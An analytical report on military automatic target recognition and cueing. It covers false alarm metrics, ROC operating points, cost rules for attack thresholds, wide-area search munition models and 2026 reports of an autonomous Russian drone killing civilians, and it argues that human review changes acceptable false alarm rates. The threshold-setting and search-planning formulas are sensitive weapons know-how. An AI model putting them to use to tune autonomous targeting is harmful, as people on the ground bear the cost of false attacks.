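# Automatic target recognition and automatic target cueing: how human review changes the acceptable false alarm rate

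## What recognition and cueing systems do, and how false alarms are counted

Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses software to find military objects in sensor data and sort them by type. The data are mostly images from infrared and video cameras, sonar, and synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. Some ATR systems act on their own findings, while others only mark places in the image, and a person judges what is there.

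A false alarm figure means little unless one knows whether a person reviews the software's detections. An infrared image of a road at night might show a parked tank and a boulder still warm from the day. A missile seeker running ATR software searches the scene, selects a target, tracks it and steers the missile into it. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) describes this sort of "fire-and-forget" missile as the most sophisticated military example of ATR and notes that its image may never reach a display. At a ground station, the software instead draws boxes around both the tank and the boulder, and an analyst rejects the boulder. The software makes the same error in both cases, but the missile may hit the boulder or something much worse to hit, while the analyst loses a few seconds.

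### Two distinctions under one set of names

In this report, automatic target recognition (ATR) means software whose output leads to action without a person checking it, unless stated otherwise. Automatic target cueing (ATC) means software that flags candidate targets for a person, who decides what they are. Each candidate is a cue, and the person who accepts or rejects it is the reviewer, who may be an image analyst, a pilot, a gunner or a sonar operator. The US Army usually calls recognition software aided target recognition (AiTR) when a human makes the final decision. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) uses the term for small drones that search an area on their own and send detections to a squad. A sergeant who tried the system liked being able to choose which detection to nominate for an attack. The Army had not yet fielded the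 system in August 2025.

The literature uses "ATR" inconsistently. Within a page, Ratches and colleagues use it both for everything from cueing an observer to autonomous attack and for a machine function that needs no human intervention. Fourteen years later, Ratches's *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (2011) reserved "ATR" for the fully autonomous case and used "AiTR" for software that annotates an image for a human. Schachter's textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* also gives a broad sense and a narrow, unaided one, then adds that most ATR systems are really AiTR systems if one considers the wider setting.

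Much of the confusion comes from mixing the question of what the machine puts out, a location or an identity, with the question of who decides. A 1997 US Air Force report by See, Davis and Kuperman on an experiment with cue boxes, *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, sorts systems by output. An ATC device marks regions of interest, and an ATR device supplies the target type. Schachter, following the terminology of an Air Force test centre, sorts by role. A system that attaches identity labels to objects is an "automatic target cuer" if its only function is to assist the operator. So a box on an analyst's screen labelled "T-72" comes from an ATR device in the first vocabulary and from a cuer in the second. Both usages are reasonable, but the second is more useful for deciding how many false alarms are acceptable, because a false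 alarm with an identity label can still lead to a missile strike unless a reviewer stops it.

A product's name is a poor guide to what the system does or how its false alarms are counted. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a radar system that does cueing, despite the paper's title, because its output goes to image analysts who establish the true target types before anything reaches a commander. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on a new "ATR" system from BAE Systems for the Army's Bradley fighting vehicles. The company promotes the system by saying that soldiers who have it do better than soldiers who don't.

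The Army's ATLAS programme changed its name in line with this distinction, replacing "Automated" with "Aided". Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* used the name "Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System" and reported that the Defense Department had revised its description of the project after an earlier Quartz story. By October 2020, the new name appeared in the title of a video by Thompson (2020), *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that the software highlighted potential targets on a screen for the operator and passed targeting data to a connected fire control system. Under either name, ATLAS is a cueing system as long as a soldier judges each highlighted object.

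### From image to report

Recognition and cueing systems can be identical internally. Schachter reduces the traditional design to two parts: a prescreener that picks out anomalies, and a classifier that rejects the remaining clutter and assigns categories. Clutter is natural or man-made background that software can mistake for a target. The output is a report that lists, at a minimum, each detected object's location, the categories the software has assigned to it and their estimated probabilities. A cueing system may present this report as graphics laid over the image.

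Dudgeon and Lacoss (1993) explain in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* that the first stage has to examine every part of the image, so its test must be computationally simple. Later stages receive fewer candidates, so they can use tests that require more computation and are more specific to the target.

A common prescreener for radar images is the constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector. It compares each spot with its surroundings. If X is the brightness of the spot, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness in a ring around it, the detector passes the spot on when

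(X − μ) / σ > K

where K is a threshold that the designer sets. A gap between the spot and the ring keeps parts of the target itself out of the background estimate. The name promises more than the method delivers: Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, point out that the false alarm rate stays constant only if the clutter follows a Gaussian distribution, and in high-resolution radar images it typically doesn't.

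The 1997 SAIP paper reports results for each stage of a recognition system run on about 30 square kilometres of clutter and 1,528 images of military vehicles. With K at 3.5, the prescreener found 95% of the targets and produced 905 false alarms. The discriminator then measured features of each candidate, such as its diameter and how its bright points were spread. This reduced the false alarms to 30 and the share of targets detected to 90%. Finally, the classifier compared each remaining candidate with stored radar templates of known vehicles, which left three false alarms and 80% of the targets.

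The chain cut false alarms by a factor of about 300 but lost 15 of every 100 targets after the prescreener had found them. A reviewer would see 905, 30 or three false alarms, depending on which stage's output is displayed.

These results date from the 1990s and don't show what current software can do. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the move since then from hand-designed features to deep neural networks that learn features from data, and on to large foundation models, with newer designs absorbing older ideas such as CFAR. The paper still defines the task as detection followed by classification, but the meaning of "detection" has changed. In early papers it often meant the prescreener alone, and it now also covers the discriminator. On the SAIP figures, that change in meaning alone would lower the reported false alarm rate from 30 per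 square kilometre to one.

The words for what comes after detection are no steadier. Ratches and colleagues set out the usual military ladder:

- Detection: telling an object from background and noise.
- Classification: telling its broad class, for instance whether a vehicle has tracks or wheels.
- Recognition: telling whether the tracked vehicle is a tank, an armoured personnel carrier or a self-propelled gun.
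- Identification: telling exactly which model it is.

Recognising an object takes a sharper image than detecting it, and identifying it takes a sharper one still. John Johnson found in the 1950s that a person needs to resolve about one pair of dark and light lines across an object's smallest dimension to detect it, four pairs to recognise it and eight to identify it. But usage of these terms varies. Dudgeon and Lacoss found people using "classification" for coarse sorting and "identification" for fine sorting, and both as synonyms for "recognition". Schachter mentions a programme that counted a person on foot as "identified" once the system could tell that he was carrying a large weapon rather than farm tools or a length of timber.

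### What counts as a false alarm

A false alarm is a machine report that matches no real target. To count false alarms, testers need a list of the real targets and a rule for matching reports to them. The rule may require the reported point to lie within some distance of the true one, or the two outlines to overlap by enough pixels. The list depends partly on judgement. Schachter notes that what engineers call image truth is more realistically expert opinion, since analysts mark the targets by eye, using whatever records the test site can give them.

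Testers also have to decide what counts as a target. If military trucks are targets, programmes may differ on whether detecting a similar civilian truck is correct or a false alarm. Some testers avoid the question by putting such objects in a "don't care" class that has no effect on the score. The answer also depends on the level of detail required, because detecting the civilian truck is correct if the software only has to find vehicles but a false alarm if it has to find military ones.

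A confuser is a non-target object that resembles a target, and testers often plant confusers deliberately. In the field trial that supplied images to See and colleagues, the target was a Scud missile launcher and the confuser was a German MAN truck carrying an air compressor, chosen because it resembled the launcher in size, number of axles and engine position. How confusing an object is also depends on the sensor. The SAIP researchers tested their classifier on 244 radar images of a HMMWV, a light military truck for which it had no template, so the correct answer was "unknown". At a resolution of 0.5 metres, the classifier misidentified 183 of the images as another vehicle, most often an armoured personnel carrier. At 0.3 metres, it misidentified 57.

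The scoring rule should sometimes depend on who reads the output. If two vehicles stand side by side and the software reports a point between them, a strict matching rule counts that as a false alarm. Schachter suggests relaxing the penalty when the system's purpose is to cut out larger regions for an operator to look at, because the operator would see both vehicles.

### Units of false alarm rate

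The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the amount of something searched. That something varies:

| Unit | Where it fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Per image or frame | Still images, display design | Depends on how much each image covers |
| Per square kilometre | Sensors looking down from aircraft or satellites | Overlapping images count the same ground twice |
| Per square degree of view | Sensors looking forward from the ground | Covers more ground the farther away it is |
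| Per hour | Continuous watch, reviewer workload | Depends on how fast the sensor searches |

A camera on a tank sees from a few metres in front of it out to the horizon, so nobody can say how much ground one of its images covers. Engineers therefore count false alarms per square degree of the camera's field of view. A field of view 2 degrees wide and 1.5 degrees high covers 3 square degrees, so a rate of 0.5 false alarms per square degree gives an average of 1.5 per image. According to Ratches and colleagues, a square degree covers about one square metre at a range of 60 metres. Area grows with the square of distance, so at 6 kilometres a square degree covers about a hectare.

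A false alarm rate that looks low per square kilometre can mean many false alarms per hour when a sensor covers a large area. The SAIP paper quotes a projection that the radar on one Global Hawk drone would collect enough data in a day to cover 140,000 square kilometres. At one false alarm per square kilometre, that would produce 140,000 false alarms a day, or about 5,800 an hour. Even a tenth of that rate would produce one about every six seconds.

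Video complicates the counting of false alarms. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and the software mistakes a rock for a vehicle in every frame, each second could count as one false alarm or 30. Schachter raises this question and leaves each project to settle it. Counted frame by frame, a rock that stays in view for a minute produces 1,800 false alarms. A person watching the screen would see one box on one rock, and would need to dismiss it only once if the software stores the answer. For cueing, it is therefore natural to count the separate decisions the reviewer has to make. A per-frame figure can greatly overstate the reviewer's workload, or understate it if the box flickers off and on and the reviewer has to look again each time.

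### Thresholds, ROC curves and operating points

The probability of detection is the share of real targets that the software reports. It is of little use alone, because software that reported a target at every pixel would score 100%. Precision, the share of reports that are real targets, complements it. The software scores each candidate on how much it resembles a target and reports those above a threshold, so both measures depend on that threshold.

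Suppose a test covers 10 square kilometres containing ten targets. The prescreener passes 1,000 objects, the ten targets and 990 pieces of clutter, to the classifier, which scores each from 0 to 1. Ratches describes the usual procedure, which is to start with the highest scores and work down, counting the true detections and false alarms so far at each step.

| Threshold | Targets reported | False alarms | Probability of detection | False alarms per km² | Precision |
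|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 12 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 9 | 51 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 390 | 1.0 | 39 | 2.5% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which engineers developed for radar in the 1950s, plots the probability of detection against false alarms. Strictly, the horizontal axis is the share of non-targets that set off a false alarm, but much of the target recognition literature uses the number of false alarms per square kilometre or square degree. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 detects two more targets but adds ten false alarms. The next step detects one more target and adds 39 false alarms, and the last detects one more and adds 339.

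The operating point is the point on the curve at which a system is set to run, here one row of the table. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve. A better sensor or algorithm raises the curve itself, so the system detects more targets for the same number of false alarms. Choosing a row requires a judgement about how bad a missed target is compared with a false alarm, which cannot be read from the curve. Each point on the curve corresponds to a different judgement.

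Precision also depends on something outside the machine. Prevalence is the share of examined objects that really are targets, in this test ten in 1,000, or 1%. Write p for prevalence, D for the probability of detection and F for the share of non-targets that the software reports. Then

precision = D × p / (D × p + F × (1 − p))

At the 0.6 threshold, D is 0.8 and F is 12/990, about 1.2%, which gives the 40% precision in the table. If the same system flies over similar ground that holds one target instead of ten, D, F and the ROC curve stay the same. But the system will now report 0.8 targets on average along with the same 12 false alarms, so precision drops to about 6%. A reviewer who found two in five cues to be real during the trial would find roughly one in sixteen to be real on patrol, even though the software works just as well. Tests on ranges with many targets therefore make any system's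 cues look more reliable than they will be where targets are rare. The SAIP figures cannot be used to estimate precision, because the researchers collected the target images and the clutter separately.

The curve also depends on the targets in the test. In the 1993 radar study, Novak and colleagues ran one chain at fixed thresholds on two sets of vehicles. It detected every uncamouflaged vehicle, as expected, because they had tuned it on those. It detected 82% of the vehicles under radar camouflage after the prescreener and 70% by the end of the chain, at the same 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre.

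An attack system may need more than a lower threshold to work well as a cueing system. Schachter argues that the idea of one curve traced by one threshold "doesn't hold up to scrutiny". A system meant to run at a very low false alarm rate needs different algorithms for best performance, and one meant to run at a very high rate needs changes too, such as a longer list of raw detections from the prescreener. In his example, one prescreener captures 95% of targets in a list of eight detections per image, while another needs a list of 64 to do the same. If the classifier has the computing power to examine only 20 detections, the second prescreener will leave out targets that no later threshold, however low, can recover.

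## The false alarm rate a system can afford when it acts without review

A machine that attacks whatever its software reports needs a threshold high enough that nearly every report is right. The threshold depends on how rare the targets are and how bad it is to attack the wrong thing, and decision theory combines these two factors in one rule.

### The cost rule for a machine acting alone

Suppose the software gives an object a score of 0.8. The likelihood ratio L compares how often targets and non-targets get that score:

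L = (chance of this score for a target) / (chance of this score for a non-target)

Let p be the prevalence, V the value of attacking a target and C the cost of attacking a non-target, and count holding fire as zero. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the object is a target are L × p / (1 − p). An attack pays on average when those odds, multiplied by V, exceed C. So the machine should report a target when

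L > ((1 − p) / p) × (C / V)

The first factor is the number of non-targets the machine examines for each target. If 1% of objects are targets, that number is 99, and a score must be 99 times as common among targets as among non-targets for an object with that score to have a 50% chance of being a target.

C covers everything lost by attacking a non-target: the munition, the chance to use it on a real target, and any people it kills. V is the gain from attacking a real target, reduced to account for the chance that the warhead fails to destroy it. Only the ratio of the two matters, so neither needs a dollar value. Anyone who sets a threshold also chooses that ratio, perhaps without realizing it.

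The likelihood ratio that the rule requires rises quickly as targets become rarer and errors costlier:

| Targets among objects examined | C is a tenth of V | C equals V | C is ten times V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 99 | 990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |

If no score that the software can produce reaches the required ratio, the machine should never attack.

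Equivalently, the rule is to attack only if the probability that the object is a target exceeds C / (C + V). If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 90%. The system must still use prevalence to calculate the probability that the object is a target, even though the threshold doesn't depend on it.

In the ten-target test from the previous section, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 added two targets and two false alarms, so under this rule an attack system should take that step only if C is less than V. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 added two targets and ten false alarms, which is worthwhile only if C is less than a fifth of V. If a wrong attack does more harm than a correct one does good, the best of the five thresholds is 0.9, where the system attacks four of the ten targets and nothing else. If the same ground held one target instead of ten, even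 the step to 0.8 would be worthwhile only if C were less than a tenth of V.

C depends on what the system attacks by mistake. Attacking a boulder wastes a munition, while attacking a bus kills its passengers. C should therefore be an average over the non-targets that get the score in question. Software can usually reject boulders more easily than buses, so the false alarms that remain after raising the threshold may be fewer but worse on average.

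### Searching a large area

If software falsely reports α targets per square kilometre, a search of A square kilometres produces αA false reports on average. Doubling the area doubles the expected number of false attacks, even with the same software and threshold. If the objects that cause false reports are scattered at random, the chance of finishing the search without a false report is e^(−αA).

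Limiting false alarms without human review was a central problem for wide-area search munitions, small flying weapons that look for their own targets. Lockheed Martin developed one, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), for the US Air Force from the 1990s. *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* (Parsch, 2006) describes a 45-kilogram weapon with a laser radar that could spend about half an hour over an area at a height of 230 metres, looking for a target with a preset signature. A list of programme goals published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) includes a search area of 50 square kilometres per munition, a unit cost of $33,000 and a "low false target attack rate", but gives no number for that rate. Another programme slide, FAS's *LOCAAS Evolution Continued*, lists advanced algorithms as a requirement for limiting false alarms in wide-area search.

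"Low" would have to mean roughly one false attack per 1,000 square kilometres (α of about 0.001) for a munition to have a 95% chance of crossing 50 square kilometres without a false attack. Under the goals, each fighter would carry 16 munitions. If all 16 searched separate 50-square-kilometre areas that held no targets, the chance of at least one false attack would be about 55%.

### The false target attack rate

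Gillen (2001), in *Cooperative Behavior Schemes*, defined the false target attack rate as the average number of munitions spent on falsely confirmed targets per square kilometre. It is the product of two quantities:

α = η × P(attack | false target)

Here η is the number of objects per square kilometre that could fool the software, and the second term is the chance that the munition attacks such an object when it encounters one. The second term depends mostly on the sensor and software, but η depends on the place and the target, so a weapon's rate varies with both. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, gives the example of a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert, which would have a much lower rate than one looking for a command van around a highway intersection.

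Jacques's model starts from the fact that such a munition can attack only once. Suppose one target is equally likely to be anywhere in the search area. The munition reaches the target only if it has not already spent itself on something else, and after searching a square kilometres the chance of that is e^(−αa). Averaging over all the places where the target might be gives the probability of encountering it:

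P(encounter) = (1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA)

The probability of mission success is then

P(success) = P(kill) × P(report) × P(encounter)

where P(report) is the chance that the software recognises the target when it meets it, and P(kill) is the chance that the attack then destroys it.

Take a search of 50 square kilometres, with P(report) and P(kill) both at 0.8 and a false target attack rate of 0.02 per square kilometre. Then αA is 1 and the probability of encountering the target is 0.63, so the mission succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.63, or about 40%. The same assumptions give the chance that the munition attacks something other than the target:

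| False target attacks per km² | Chance of encountering the target | Mission success | Chance of attacking something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 62% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 79% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.02 | 63% | 40% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 13% | 84% |
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 98% |

Jacques found that mission success begins to drop quickly when the false target attack rate rises above 0.01 per square kilometre. Better recognition of real targets helps little once the rate is high. At 0.1, raising P(report) from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts mission success only from 13% to 14%, while cutting the rate to 0.01 lifts it to 50%. Gillen found that the number of munitions needed for an 80% chance of success was also far more sensitive to the false target attack rate than to P(report).

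More targets make false attacks less damaging to the mission. Jacques also modelled an area with an average of one target per ten square kilometres, where attacking any of them counts as success. With the same 50 square kilometres and a false target attack rate of 0.1, his formula gives a success probability of about 36%, compared with 13% for the single target. The improvement again comes from prevalence, since the munition is more likely to encounter a target before something it mistakes for one. It would still attack a false target more than half the time.

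Using more munitions can also raise the chance of success, but it adds false attacks that the success figure doesn't count. Suppose ten munitions divide the 50 square kilometres equally, at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per square kilometre. The munition whose sector contains the target now has a 50% chance of destroying it, but each of the other nine has a 39% chance of attacking something that isn't a target. On average, the ten would make nearly four false attacks for an even chance of destroying one target.

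### A second machine as a check

Requiring two munitions to agree can reduce false attacks without human review. Jacques simulated a pair flying the same path. In one version, either could attack as soon as it reported a target. In the other, both attacked, but only after the second munition confirmed the first one's report. If their errors are independent and each falsely attacks one in ten of the false targets it meets, the pair will falsely attack only one in a hundred. But the pair also misses more real targets. With P(report) at 0.8, both recognise a real target only 64% of the time.

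| False target attacks per km² | P(kill) | Success without confirmation | Success with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.8 | 72% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 61% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 20% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 14% | 38% |

Confirmation more than doubled the success rate when false attacks were common, but slightly reduced it when they were rare and the warhead was good.

Two copies of the same software looking at the same object are unlikely to make independent errors. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of non-target, which the software mistakes for targets 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. They make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the non-targets, so the average error rate is 10%. If the first munition has wrongly reported an object as a target, the object is more likely to be of the kind with the 20% error rate, and the chance that the second munition makes the same mistake rises to 14.5%.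 Approaching from a different direction should make the errors less alike, and Jacques recommends planning search patterns to take account of this.

### Capping false attacks

Jacques's success formula counts a false attack only as a wasted munition. It gives the same result whether the munition hit a rock or a school bus. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, a dissertation that Jacques supervised with Meir Pachter on the committee, treats the harm separately. Manned systems have relied on people as an additional check against collateral damage, Kish notes, and autonomous systems remove that check by definition. He therefore has the mission planner set a limit b on the probability of false attacks and looks for the search plan that does best within it:

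maximise P(at least n target attacks), subject to P(at least m false attacks) ≤ b

The planner chooses n, m and b, and so does not need to state a ratio of C to V. A tight limit still has the same effect as a high C.

In Kish's hypothetical example, a commander wants more than a 50% chance of attacking a target known to be somewhere in a heavily defended area, and less than a 30% chance of attacking anything else. The analysts have a map of the density of false targets in each part of the area and an ROC curve for the sensor. They work out the best threshold schedule for vehicles with one, two, three and five warheads, but none meets both conditions. Going beyond five warheads makes almost no difference, so the commander has to accept a lower chance of success or a higher chance of a false attack, or find a better system.

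The best threshold changes during the flight. It should be stricter where false targets are dense and more permissive where they are sparse. If the vehicle has only one warhead, the threshold should also become more permissive as time runs out, because a false attack ends the search and a later one leaves less of it undone. That part of C shrinks during the flight, while the harm to anyone on the ground stays the same. If false targets are equally dense along the whole route, people near the end therefore face a higher risk per square kilometre than people near the start. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, worked out such threshold schedules for a munition hunting a single target among randomly scattered false ones.

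LOCAAS moved towards human review. According to Parsch, it searched for and destroyed a target fully autonomously for the first time in a March 2003 test. Lockheed Martin then added a two-way satellite link, because attacking with no way for an operator to intervene is undesirable in many tactical situations. Air & Space Forces Magazine described a later flight in which the munition searched a planned area and reported targets, and the Air Force Research Laboratory supplied an operator. With an operator involved, LOCAAS was closer to a cueing system, though it used the same seeker. Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* lists the programme as cancelled.

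### The Scientific Advisory Board's figures

The search models need real values for detection and false alarms. The US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the service on technology, published some for radar imagery. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, the report of the Board's study, describes tests in which third parties ran several developers' algorithms on images withheld from the developers. The images had a resolution of 0.3 metres and included 12 types of target and 15 confuser vehicles. The results at two operating points were:

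| | Detecting 90% of targets | Detecting 50% of targets |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from clutter, per km² | about 1 | 0.02 |
| Targets sorted correctly by type | 85% | 95% |
| Non-target objects called targets | 50% | 10% |

Reducing false alarms from clutter by a factor of 50 meant losing four of every nine detected targets, a worthwhile tradeoff for a weapon searching a wide area.

The bottom row is more worrying because, at the 90% setting, the algorithms called half of the non-target objects targets and assigned them a type. Among non-target vehicles about the size of the targets, the share was 90%. The algorithms were therefore about as likely to report a vehicle of that size when it was not a target as when it was. The likelihood ratio of such a report was about 1, so it was practically no evidence that the vehicle was a target.

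The stricter setting did better, but probably not well enough. It detected 50% of targets and mistook 10% of non-targets for targets, so its reports had an average likelihood ratio of 5. If one vehicle in 20 is a target and C equals V, the cost rule requires a ratio of 19. At a ratio of 5, only about one report in five would be right.

These errors can also outnumber the false alarms from clutter. If each square kilometre holds one vehicle like the non-targets in the test, the 10% error adds 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre to the 0.02 from clutter, making the total six times the clutter figure. More traffic would raise it further. The Board complained that most development and testing did not examine how well algorithms reject non-targets, which "could be allies, industrial vehicles, or civilians".

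The Board concluded that ATR was "not yet ready for fully autonomous weapon release or targeting applications". The technical reasons were that it produced too many false alarms and did not identify targets reliably enough. These problems and limits on hardware size, weight and power also led to constraints under military law and the rules of engagement. For near-term use with radar images, the Board recommended a restricted set of targets, training on non-targets, lower detection rates and human interaction. Ratches and colleagues had reached a similar view in 1997, calling acceptable autonomous operation "still an unattainable goal".

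### Why terminal guidance is different

The Board judged one autonomous use, terminal guidance, to be "entirely within the state of the art". In terminal guidance, the weapon uses recognition software at the end of its flight to find a target that a person has already chosen. The software may correct for errors in navigation or in the target's reported location, or select the exact point to hit.

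The Board reasoned that the search area at this stage is small enough to make false alarms unlikely, so the software can run at a high probability of detection. Jacques's formula shows how much the size of the search area matters. Suppose a single-shot weapon with the Board's detection and clutter figures searches for one target, either in 50 square kilometres or in a box of 0.1 square kilometres, roughly 300 metres on a side.

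| Search area | Setting | Attacks the target | Attacks something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km² | 90% detection, 1 false alarm per km² | 2% | 98% |
| 50 km² | 50% detection, 0.02 per km² | 32% | 50% |
| 0.1 km² | 90% detection, 1 per km² | 86% | 5% |
| 0.1 km² | 50% detection, 0.02 per km² | 50% | under 0.2% |

Over the wide area, the permissive setting is unusable and the strict one is still unacceptable for most purposes. In the small box, the permissive setting hits the target 86% of the time. Compared with the strict setting, it adds about 36 percentage points of correct attacks and about five points of wrong ones, so it is better as long as C is less than roughly seven times V.

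The cost rule leads to the same conclusion. Once a person has found a target and drawn a box around it, perhaps one in two or one in five of the target-like objects inside the box is the real target, instead of one in thousands, so the required likelihood ratio is much lower.

The table counts only clutter, so its figures hold only if the box contains nothing that closely resembles the target. If a civilian truck of similar size is parked beside the target, the Board's 90% figure applies to that truck, and the size of the box gives little protection. Terminal guidance also does not correct the operator's mistakes. If the operator has chosen the wrong building, better guidance makes the weapon more likely to hit it.

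Guidance systems already in service by 2005 were used for similarly narrow tasks. Tomahawk cruise missiles carried software that compared the ground below with stored images, but only to update their navigation. The Board found that the few successful systems all had limited objectives and had been developed over repeated cycles.

### Machine-guided drones in 2025 and 2026

Terminal guidance by machine vision is now common in the war in Ukraine. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link near the end of its flight, the drone can still hit its target if software keeps the target in view and steers towards it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that by August 2026 neither side had used machine vision at scale in any other way. The operator chose the target, and the drone locked on and finished the attack. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна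 далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, describes drones and missiles that keep guiding themselves after losing contact with the operator. It adds that Ukrainian intelligence has reported some that can search for and choose targets themselves.

On July 6, 2026, a drone of that second sort, a Russian Molniya, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Meduza, investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that on the approach the software selects a final target that it has been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calling the attack the first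 documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

All three accounts draw on the New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and on specialists who examined wreckage. The physical evidence for autonomy is fairly strong. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal one sent no radio signals. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. These held terrain images and code that listed the kinds of objects to attack.

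The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before reaching its target. Nothing in the account suggests that the software mistook something else for a propane tank, so the deaths should not be read as a false alarm. Humans chose the petrol station as the destination. A test that counted only recognition errors might have scored the flight as correct, even though three people died.

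The Molniya drones fall between terminal guidance and wide-area search because a person picks the place, which keeps the area small, but the software picks the object. A Swedish test divided the work similarly. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that the drone bombed a target it had selected itself but relied on a map that a person had drawn. If such a map restricts where the drone may attack, it reduces A in the search formula, which lowers the number of false attacks without any improvement in the software.

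An opponent can have the opposite effect by adding false targets, which raise η, the density of objects that can fool the software. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses such dummies in describing the growing use of AI-equipped drones in the war. Losing a cheap drone to a dummy may matter little to the side that launched it, and because the lost munition is part of C, its low price weakens one reason for a strict threshold. The remaining reason is the harm to people on the ground, and the rule produces a strict threshold only if whoever sets it gives that harm enough weight.

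Neither Meduza nor The Insider gives a probability of detection or a false alarm rate for the Molniya software, so it cannot be placed on an ROC curve from their accounts. The Board's 2005 figures cannot fill the gap, because deep networks have since replaced the methods it tested and current software may do far better. Even much better software, though, would often attack the wrong thing when searching a large area. Suppose that software still detects 90% of targets but produces only one false alarm from clutter per 100 square kilometres, a hundred times fewer than in the Board's tests. A single-shot weapon searching 50 square kilometres for one target would attack it 71% of the time and something else 23% of the time. If the weapon searched only 0.1 square kilometres, it would attack something else about once in 1,800 flights.

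## How a human check changes the best detection threshold

When a person checks the machine's reports, a false alarm leads to an attack only if the reviewer makes the same mistake. Hintz (1991), in *A measure of the information gain attributable to cueing*, wrote that high false alarm rates had kept recognisers from launching weapons by themselves and had turned them into "cuers" for trained observers. Adding a reviewer doesn't change the software or its ROC curve, but it does change the best threshold, usually making it much lower.

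### Two filters in series

The machine is the first filter and the reviewer is the second. Let h be the share of true cues that the reviewer accepts, and f the share of false cues that the reviewer accepts. Then

system detections = machine detections × h

system false alarms = machine false alarms × f

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) gives a hypothetical example from air cargo screening, where the second filter is a more expensive scanner instead of a person. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain explosives. The first scanner flags 90 of those and 500 harmless items. The second scanner examines these 590 items and flags 88 of the real threats and 20 of the harmless items, so h is 0.98 and f is 0.04. Precision rises from 15% to 81%. The second scanner's task is easier in one respect, because 15% of the items it examines are threats, compared with 1% of the original cargo.

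Twelve threats still get onto the aircraft, ten of them because the first scanner raised no alarm. A second filter can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover targets that the first filter missed unless the reviewer also searches the whole image unaided. This is the basic reason for a cueing system to use a low detection threshold.

### The threshold for showing a cue

Take an object that has probability q of being a target. If the machine doesn't flag it, nothing happens, and the value is zero. If the machine does flag it, someone has to spend a review on it, which costs r in the same units as V, the value of attacking a target, and C, the cost of attacking a non-target. The expected value of showing the cue is

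q × hV − (1 − q) × fC − r

The review costs r whether or not the object is a target, so this equals q(hV − r) − (1 − q)(fC + r). It is positive when the odds q / (1 − q) exceed (r + fC) / (hV − r). As in the rule for a machine acting alone, those odds are L × p / (1 − p), where L is the likelihood ratio of the object's score and p is the prevalence. So the machine should flag the object when

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (r + fC) / (hV − r)

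If r is larger than hV, even a certain target isn't worth a review and the machine should flag nothing.

When reviews take almost no time or effort, the cueing threshold is the act-alone threshold multiplied by f/h. Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer accepts 95% of true cues (h = 0.95) and 2% of false ones (f = 0.02). The cueing threshold is then about one forty-seventh of the act-alone threshold. The machine can cue on weaker evidence because the reviewer's acceptance is itself evidence that the object is a target. If 1% of objects are targets and C equals V, a machine needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to act alone but only about 2 to cue this reviewer, so it should show the reviewer any object with more than about a 2% chance of being a target.

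A worse reviewer supplies less of the evidence, so with f at 0.2 the required ratio is 21. The threshold also goes back up if each review incurs a loss. With f at 0.02, the required ratio is 3.2 if that loss is a hundredth of V, 14 if it is a tenth, and 114 if it is half. In the last case, the machine should be stricter with a reviewer than without one.

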